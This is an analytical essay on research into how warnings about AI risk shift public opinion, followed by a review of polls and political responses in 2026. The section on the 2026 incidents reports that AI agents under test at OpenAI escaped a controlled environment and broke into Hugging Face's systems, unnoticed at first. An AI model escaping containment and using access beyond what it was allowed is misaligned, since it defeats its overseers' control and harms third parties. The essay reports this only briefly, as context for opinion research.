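In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, for example by saying that it thinks, affects readers' opinions. They found little effect. To check that one session of reading could change opinions at all, they gave another 100 Americans excerpts from three published articles about severe dangers from AI. They called this the "Doomsday" condition and analysed the answers of the 97 who passed a reading test.

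Afterwards these readers took a less positive view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues calculated that the data were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions about AI's effect on society had changed than if they had stayed the same. For safety testing, the figure was 37. These ratios, called Bayes factors, measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the change. But with 97 people, a ratio of 147,000 is possible only if the average change was at least about half the standard deviation of the individual changes, which is substantial.

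People's forecasts of whether AI would replace doctors, teachers and other experts hardly changed. The results were inconclusive for beliefs about whether humans could lose control of AI, which one would expect these articles to affect.

The measured change may be partly due to the questions. To avoid repeating themselves, Hou and colleagues asked different questions about loss of control and safety testing before and after the reading. If the later safety questions tended to get more pessimistic answers, confidence would appear to fall even if nobody had changed their mind. The result on AI's effect on society is more trustworthy because that question stayed the same. The researchers could have accounted for the different questions by subtracting the change among the 718 people in the other groups, who also answered both sets, but they looked only at the change within the Doomsday group.

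The study of the March 2026 Harvard lecture, where Soares spoke about the danger of extinction, had the same problem and no comparison group. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, while the mean rose by only about six points. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the middle of its range, so any rise in the median had to be at least 20 points. Of the 89, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and six a lower one.

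The changes depended on how much people said they had already heard about the subject. (The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing.)

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

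The familiar and unfamiliar groups started with similar estimates, so the familiar group was not simply closer to the top of the scale. Gerber and Green's model predicts this pattern, which also fits the small changes among the AI experts Field surveyed. The fall among the Harvard experts is weak evidence because it comes from two people.

Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. A person who had just heard several arguments that surprised her might conclude that she had known less than she thought, and call herself a beginner. Persuasion would then lower reported familiarity, and the table would exaggerate the contrast. Asking the question before the event would have avoided this.

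Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who took the first survey would be 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

The audience was already more likely than other surveyed groups to agree with the 2023 statement on extinction. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 attendees agreed, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey and 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll. The event therefore could not raise that share much, although the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

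The organisers could have created a comparison group by holding the event on two evenings a week apart, randomly assigning each attendee to one, and surveying both groups after the first evening. That would have been especially useful because Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk.

The messages also affected people's confidence differently in the two kinds of study. The Harvard audience became more confident in its estimates, especially newcomers. In the energy experiment, people who read any of the texts rated themselves less informed about AI and the environment than people who read nothing, by about four or five points on a scale from 0 to 100. A short text may alert readers to a question they had never considered, while an hour of discussion gives them time to settle on an answer.

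### Best-worst scaling

Unlike the studies above, a survey by Trippenbach and colleagues compared warnings about catastrophe with warnings about jobs or children to see which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025.

The study used best-worst scaling, which market researchers also call MaxDiff. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw a different set of four of the 18 messages and picked the most and least compelling. Each message appeared about 3,500 times in total.

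Suppose ten people see the same four messages, and each picks the most compelling and the least compelling. A simple score for each message is the number who picked it as most compelling, minus the number who picked it as least compelling, divided by ten.

| Message about | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 5 | 1 | +0.4 |
| Children | 3 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Inequality | 1 | 3 | −0.2 |
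| Extinction | 1 | 6 | −0.5 |

Like the standard question about the country's most important problem, the method forces people to choose. Each answer also provides a lot of information, because naming the best and worst of four messages settles five of the six possible comparisons between them.

But best-worst scaling measures only how messages compare with one another, not their effect on readers. The scores in the example add up to zero, as they would for any set of messages. The jobs message could rank first and the extinction message last whether all four persuaded every reader or none persuaded anyone.

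People may also find a message compelling because they already agree with it. Suppose 70% of the public thinks AI threatens jobs and 25% thinks it could cause extinction. A jobs message raises the first figure to 72%, and an extinction message raises the second to 32%. Most people would still pick the jobs message as more compelling because they already believe it, even though the extinction message changed more minds. This is a practical concern because Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought present harms were much more likely than a catastrophe before they had read anything.

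In the actual survey, messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, though it came fourth out of six among 18-to-24-year-olds. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, particularly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Such weapons are one way AI might cause a catastrophe, so people may have disliked the abstract idea of extinction more than the scale of the disaster.

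Each theme had three messages, so one poorly received message could lower a theme's score a lot. Mental health scored poorly largely because of a message in which someone says that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. The other two mental health messages were picked as best about as often as worst. Different wording might also have raised the score for existential risk, although Trippenbach and colleagues think the theme mattered more than how they presented it.

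Messages about jobs scored highest, but they may lead people to retrain rather than take political action, which the scores do not measure. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but seldom connected this with politics. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain or protect their position.

The researchers have an interest in the outcome. Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand stricter AI policy, and their co-authors work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They worry about extinction themselves, so they had no motive to make it look like a poor theme, but they did have a use for a result that clearly favoured one theme. They plan to mobilise people over everyday harms and then push for measures, such as independent audits and testing before release, that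 would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They acknowledge that this might fail, for example if politicians respond only with age limits for chatbots.

The suggestion that a popular movement about catastrophic risk could be counterproductive goes beyond the data. Showing that would have required a comparison group that saw no message.

### The six studies side by side

| Study | When | Participants | Compared with | Main result |
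|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | February–June 2024 | 10,800 Americans and Britons | No headlines | AI's capability to cause catastrophe up 0.25–0.28 (scale 1–5), no consistent fall for present harms |
| *Science Communication* experiment | May 2024 | About 3,000 Americans | No article | After risks, expectations of AI down 0.80 and support for regulation up 0.21 (scale 1–7) |
| Brodeur and colleagues | 2025 | 2,142 Americans | No text | After negative text, view of AI's environmental effect down 29 and support for regulation up 5 (scale −100 to 100) |
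| Trippenbach and colleagues | October 2025 | 1,063 Americans | Other messages | Jobs and children most compelling, existential risk least |
| Hou and colleagues, Doomsday readers | January–May 2026 | 97 Americans | Same people beforehand | View of AI's effect on society more negative |
| Kestin and Soares | March 2026 | 89 people at a lecture | Same people beforehand | Average estimate of the risk up 6 points out of 100 |

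All five studies that measured change found that people's views moved, on average, towards what they had read or heard. This held for both good and bad news about AI, and for headlines as well as an hour-long lecture. In Germany too, people trusted AI more after reading an article that presented it as progress, according to *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*. No study found a backfire effect (views moving away from the message) in its sample as a whole, which agrees with Wood and Porter's findings on corrections.

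The effect sizes are harder to compare. Headlines about catastrophe moved beliefs by about 7% of the scale, half as much as the articles about everyday risks and energy. This doesn't show that catastrophe is a less persuasive subject, because five headlines contain less argument than a 400-word article. People had also probably never thought about AI's electricity use, so there was more room to change their minds. The questions also differed in how closely they matched the text. For example, reading that AI uses as much power as a country nearly answers the question of whether it is bad for the environment.

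Much of the apparent conflict between the studies arises because they measured different things. Hoes and Gilardi asked what people believed after reading about catastrophe, while Trippenbach and colleagues asked which of several messages people preferred. The same person could come away from the headlines thinking a catastrophe more likely, then choose a message about jobs because her job worries her more. The low score for warnings about extinction therefore does not show that people reject them, and people who came to see a catastrophe as more likely may still not act on that belief.

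These results cannot settle a disagreement about strategy. Trippenbach and colleagues assume that anger about jobs or children will lead to laws that also guard against catastrophe. A skeptic could accept every figure in their survey and still campaign on extinction, arguing that people who want protection from job losses will be satisfied when they get it.

### Lasting effects and action

In all five studies of change, people answered the final questions in the same session as the message or straight after the event. Among the experiments on AI messages, only the one by Battiston and colleagues included a later follow-up, and its effects on policy preferences had disappeared within about two months. The effects of a longer argument or a shocking story might last longer, but nobody has tested this with a message about extinction.

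There is even less evidence about action, and people's stated intentions are inconsistent. Brodeur and colleagues' participants said they would use AI less in future, by about nine points, after reading the negative text about energy. But they were no less interested than the control group in buying AI-enabled thermostats and washing machines, and no less willing to pay for a chatbot subscription. Trippenbach and colleagues designed their survey with action in mind, but they recorded only which messages people chose. Hoes and Gilardi's measures included a petition for responsible AI development, though the results in their article are about beliefs.

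Real behaviour is difficult to study because few participants take any action. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, about 3% of participants went on to sign a petition. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 4%, researchers would need about 5,300 people in each group, whereas Hoes and Gilardi's largest experiment had about 1,200.

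## The incidents and insider warnings of 2026

In the experiments, researchers gave people warnings to read, and most of the warnings described things that had not happened. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke out of a test and attacked another company. In September, employees of a leading AI company said publicly that the technology they build might kill everyone. If earlier arguments failed mainly because the danger seemed hypothetical, these events should have persuaded many more people.

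### What people learned, and when

In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, when the agents got out of a controlled environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither company knew at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, and more details emerged over the following weeks.

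On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. A third researcher, Samuel Marks, said developers carry on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think they are racing less responsible rivals, Common Dreams reported. A few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

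Unlike the break-in, the September warnings consisted mostly of old arguments. Axios points out that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, had already put the risk of extinction at 10–20%, and Musk had gone as high as 20%. People who followed the subject therefore learned little from Hubinger's figure, but millions of others learned for the first time that people who build AI make such estimates. Some readers took his post for marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion.

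The arguments also seem to have reached more people than the break-in did. In August, most participants in focus groups had not heard of the break-in, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). By 20 September, 69% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The comparison is rough, because the focus groups were small and people overstate how closely they follow the news. But it suggests that 2026 was a weaker test of how events affect public opinion than it looks, since much of the public may have heard about the break-in late or not at all.

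### Changes within the same poll

Many of the Americans whom these events might have alarmed were already uneasy about AI. In a 15–18 May poll reported by Fox News (2026), 77% of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. In the same poll, 80% said rules should put protecting the public first, and 19% said promoting innovation. In late June, 52% of Americans told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9% said they were more excited than concerned (Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*).

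Comparing figures from different pollsters would misrepresent how public concern changed next, because the pollsters asked different questions and counted different answers as worry. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In a Politico poll from 13–15 September, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. In the ABC News poll in October, 33% saw a high risk of extinction. Reading these figures in date order would give the false impression that fear collapsed within weeks.

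Only a few poll questions allow comparison over time. Reuters/Ipsos has asked since March 2026 whether AI's effect on society is negative. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* includes results going back to 2023. Pew's question dates back to 2021, though Pew has slightly changed how it introduces the subject.

| Answer | Earlier | Later | Events in between | Source |
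|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited, compared with the reverse | about 2 to 1 (November 2021) | more than 5 to 1 (June 2026) | ChatGPT's release, but not the break-in | Roser |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals | 42% (2023) | 61% (2026) | Three years of AI news | YouGov |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, conservatives | 45% (2023) | 44% (2026) | Three years of AI news | YouGov |
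| AI's effect on society is negative | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) | The September warnings | The Straits Times |

The last row comes closest to measuring opinion before and after the warnings. The September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll was about as large, the difference has a margin of error of about 4 points, so a 3-point rise may be chance. The September result was the highest in the series, but the series was only six months old. The most prominent month of AI warnings so far therefore moved general opinion by a few points at most.

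The 19-point rise among liberals is too large to be chance. Even if YouGov had questioned only 300 liberals each time, the margin of error on the change would be about 8 points. But the rise could have come at any time in the three years between the polls. Another repeated question suggests that much of it came early. In October 2026, 62% of voters feared for humanity's future, about the same as in August 2025, although the break-in and the warnings both came between those dates.

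Conservatives' worry about extinction did not rise, which fits the idea that people take cues from their party's leaders. In the week after Amodei's call, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

### Slowing down

Support for slowing AI development was high in September, but it is unclear whether it had grown. Reuters/Ipsos found that 55% thought a slowdown would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause development to reduce risks, while 31% wanted to continue. Both are one-time results, and polls in 2023 had already found majorities for a pause or a slower pace.

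In a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16–18 September, most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use them to harm others. But very few wanted to end AI development, partly because they hoped for medical discoveries, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

Most respondents to that survey also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended two days later, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Both results can be right because CBS let people say that they wanted to beat China and wanted to slow down, while Reuters/Ipsos made them choose. Politicians who want to continue at full speed and those who want strict rules can each cite one of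 these polls.

### Attention and behaviour

Attention to AI probably rose more than worry did. The parties said little about AI in late 2024, but it was a campaign issue by the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, 56% of voters in exit polling said AI and data centers were crucial to or a major factor in their decision.

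That question combined two subjects, so a voter angry about her electricity bill and a voter afraid of extinction would both have said yes. It also mentioned AI, whereas in the standard measure of salience, people name a problem themselves. Axios noted in September that Americans had soured on AI over jobs, power bills and data centers long before most of them heard about extinction. The warnings may therefore have added little to public concern that was already growing.

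In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken after the election, 52% of respondents wanted the new Congress to focus on regulating AI, compared with 67% for lowering health costs and 62% for ending the war with Iran, according to Truthout's *Post-Midterm Poll Finds That Two-Thirds of Americans Disapprove of Trump*. Nine in ten wanted Congress to deal with the cost of living in its first 100 days, according to The Straits Times' *Most Americans want new Democratic Congress to end Trump's Iran war*. Respondents could choose as many of these as they liked, so the 52% doesn't mean that half the country would give up another priority for AI rules.

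The only figures on changed behaviour come from Britain, where the polling firm Opinium asked people whether recent warnings had affected how they use AI. Almost one in four said they had stopped or cut back, including about a third of 18-to-34-year-olds, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. The great majority of all those who changed their use had cut back rather than stopped.

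This effect would be remarkable if real, since most experiments have barely changed behaviour. But people are bad at judging why they do things, and someone who has read weeks of alarming headlines may feel that "I use it less" is the sensible answer. Someone who had tried a chatbot only twice could truthfully give the same answer without having changed much. AI companies could check the claim by comparing British usage in August and October with the same months a year earlier. Even a 5% fall would show up clearly in their records.

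### The dial tests of July and August

Engagious, which tests political messages, ran focus groups while the story of the break-in was coming out, to find a script that would win support for AI safety rules. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial as they listened to a script to show whether they liked what they were hearing. Engagious tested conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, first on 28–29 July and again on 13 and 20 August.

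The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in. It reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and horrified many participants. A danger that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible to them.

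An incident might persuade people whom an executive cannot. Like Ben, they may expect insiders to warn of danger whether or not it is real. Agents that broke into another company are harder to dismiss, though a sceptic could still say that the break-in shows careless testing and reveals little about extinction. The October ABC News poll fits this distinction. In it, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, more than for any other danger in ABC's report, with majorities in every partisan group. Only 33% saw a high risk of extinction. There is no earlier poll to compare these figures with, so the break-in may have had nothing to do with these views.

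The dial tests are weak evidence that the incident caused the difference between rounds. Engagious gives neither the number of participants nor their scores. If each round had 20 conservatives and 30% of those in the first found the danger plausible, the figure in the second would have to be about 70% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each round also had new participants, so the August groups may have been easier to persuade.

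The script changed in other ways too. The July version included the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users rejected because they did not feel dumber. The August version included the claim that AI is dehumanizing, which scored much better. It also contained an acknowledgment that the danger sounded like science fiction, perhaps to address the objection before listeners could raise it. A listener who had agreed with the opening would be more willing to believe what followed. Listeners went on to mention *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and several episodes of *Star Trek*.

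Researchers could isolate the effect of the incident by giving two randomly assigned groups scripts that differ only in the passage about evidence. With about 390 conservatives in each group, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. A third group could hear about the break-in from Amodei, which would show whether the message is less persuasive coming from him.

In July, participants supported all six proposed measures, including government testing of AI systems, a "kill switch" for emergencies and more say for citizens over data centers, whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. This result was less noticed but may matter more for policy, because if it holds more widely, campaigners who want testing rules may not need to persuade anyone that AI could end the world. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation" because they distrusted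 bureaucracy. Some conservative men objected that nothing would bind China if America restrained itself, and most of them favored a binding international agreement.

### Congress before and after the warnings

Legislators were also alarmed before the summer. In about April, a House subcommittee held a little-noticed roundtable with AI executives and academics. Anthropic had recently announced Mythos, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. SecurityWeek's *Lawmakers Gathered Quietly to Talk About AI* reports that members of both parties voiced fears. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, said he did not think AI would kill us, but he urged the government to pay for safety research.

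People at that meeting appeared to have several motives. Members cited Mythos as evidence. Dave Min, a California Democrat, spoke of people in members' districts who would soon feel the effects. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, praised the industry and asked how districts could attract AI firms. One witness, a former Pentagon official, warned that the country could lose its lead if Congress neglected national security. Because the meeting was a discussion rather than a vote, nobody had to decide which of these motives mattered most.

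In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that the two had joined forces the week before Coxon resigned, so his warning cannot have prompted the proposal. But the warning did give them an argument for it, and Sanders quickly pointed out that the people who build AI admit it could threaten humanity. He also invited senators to a briefing on its dangers.

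Most members of Congress took no public action. The Senate committee responsible for technology had no AI hearings planned for the next four months, according to a policy researcher quoted by Common Dreams, and the House was in recess until November. A few weeks of inaction before an election is poor evidence of what legislators believed, because those who were worried but busy campaigning would have behaved the same way as those who disbelieved the warnings.

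### The president and the September accord

President Trump rejected the warnings within days. By 14 September he was playing down the concerns and arguing that America had to beat China, according to Raw Story's *'People despise Trump' on red hot issue sweeping the nation* (2026). He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

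On 29 September he nevertheless met technology executives at the White House and announced that they had signed a voluntary "constitution" to police themselves. In early October he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force".

Public pressure is a more plausible explanation for the president's support of a voluntary accord than new evidence, since he called the warnings a hoax. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that only 31% approved of how he was handling AI in the AP-NORC poll from 24–28 September. With the midterms five weeks away, a voluntary accord let him show some action without slowing anyone down, which also suited his argument about China.

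Industry lobbying is a limited explanation for Trump's choice of a voluntary accord, because the industry was divided. The heads of some leading companies wanted a slowdown so that government regulation could catch up, according to the Los Angeles Times, while investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were funding a political group that wanted lighter rules. If Trump was following the industry, he was following those who wanted lighter rules. But he would probably have chosen a voluntary accord because of rivalry with China alone, so we can't tell from the accord by itself whose advice he took.

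People could test whether his concern about China explains his resistance to rules. That concern is a reason to oppose rules that slow American developers, but a much weaker reason to oppose rules that take them little time to follow, such as a duty to report incidents. If he also resists those, China is probably not his only reason.

### California and Europe

Governor Newsom signed California's law on catastrophic AI risks in September 2025, before any of these events, so neither the break-in nor the resignation can explain it. His veto of a stricter bill the year before suggests that the strength of the evidence mattered to him. Rivalry with China gives a state less reason than the federal government to hold back on regulation, because foreign policy is a federal responsibility.

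Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, gave the clearest official response to the insider warnings. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that she joined the calls for a pause in her annual speech in September, arguing that if the developers were clear about the danger, Europe should be too. She invited the main AI companies to discuss how the European Union could support their efforts to control the pace.

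She cited the insiders as her reason, which is better evidence of their influence than timing alone. But Europe would lose little from a slowdown, as it has almost no developers of the most advanced models and could use the time to catch up. Public opinion also made her statement politically safe. In a Politico poll of the United States, Canada and four European countries, 45% to 51% of adults in each country supported a pause, though the results came out a week after she spoke.

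### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, with their largest majorities since at least 2008. Two groups had campaigned over AI. Leading the Future, backed by Brockman and the investor Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million promoting candidates who favour light regulation. Public First, backed by Amodei and other AI safety advocates, spent more than $63 million on the other side, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

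Both groups claimed success. Of Leading the Future's 48 candidates for Congress, 41 won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. These figures are weak evidence about voters, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races that had a result by 4 November and where AI or cryptocurrency groups had spent money, and found that the side those groups backed lost nine.

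This still doesn't show that voters punished candidates for taking the industry's money. Several of the losers were Republicans in a year when voters turned against Republicans over prices and the war. Darline Graham lost her Senate seat in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points, despite more than $4 million from the network that wants light regulation. Republicans without AI money also lost. A fairer test would compare the swing in races where AI was an issue with the swing in similar races where it was not.

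Money did not guarantee victory for supporters of regulation either. In June Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary in Manhattan even though Public First spent $15 million to help him, compared with the $8 million Leading the Future spent against him. His defeat mobilised AI safety advocates, and Brockman later withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after protests from OpenAI's staff.

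Local votes are better evidence of what people wanted, because they concerned a single subject. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centers. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio both used unease about data centers in their winning campaigns. As in the polls, though, opposition to data centers need not reflect fear of AI itself.

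Politicians' beliefs about why people voted as they did may matter more than the voters' actual reasons. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, predicted that members of Congress would now fear voters on this issue more than they feared the industry's money. Casar called AI a top priority for the new Democratic majority in the House, and Senator Ed Markey promised that technology executives would receive many subpoenas. Until now, companies have chosen whether to release their evidence, but hearings would give legislators access to it.

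Passing new laws will be harder than issuing subpoenas. The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto whatever passed. Some of the candidates the group funded may still vote for regulation. After the election, Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the main recipients of its money, called for federal guardrails and said AI "could also destroy our kids".
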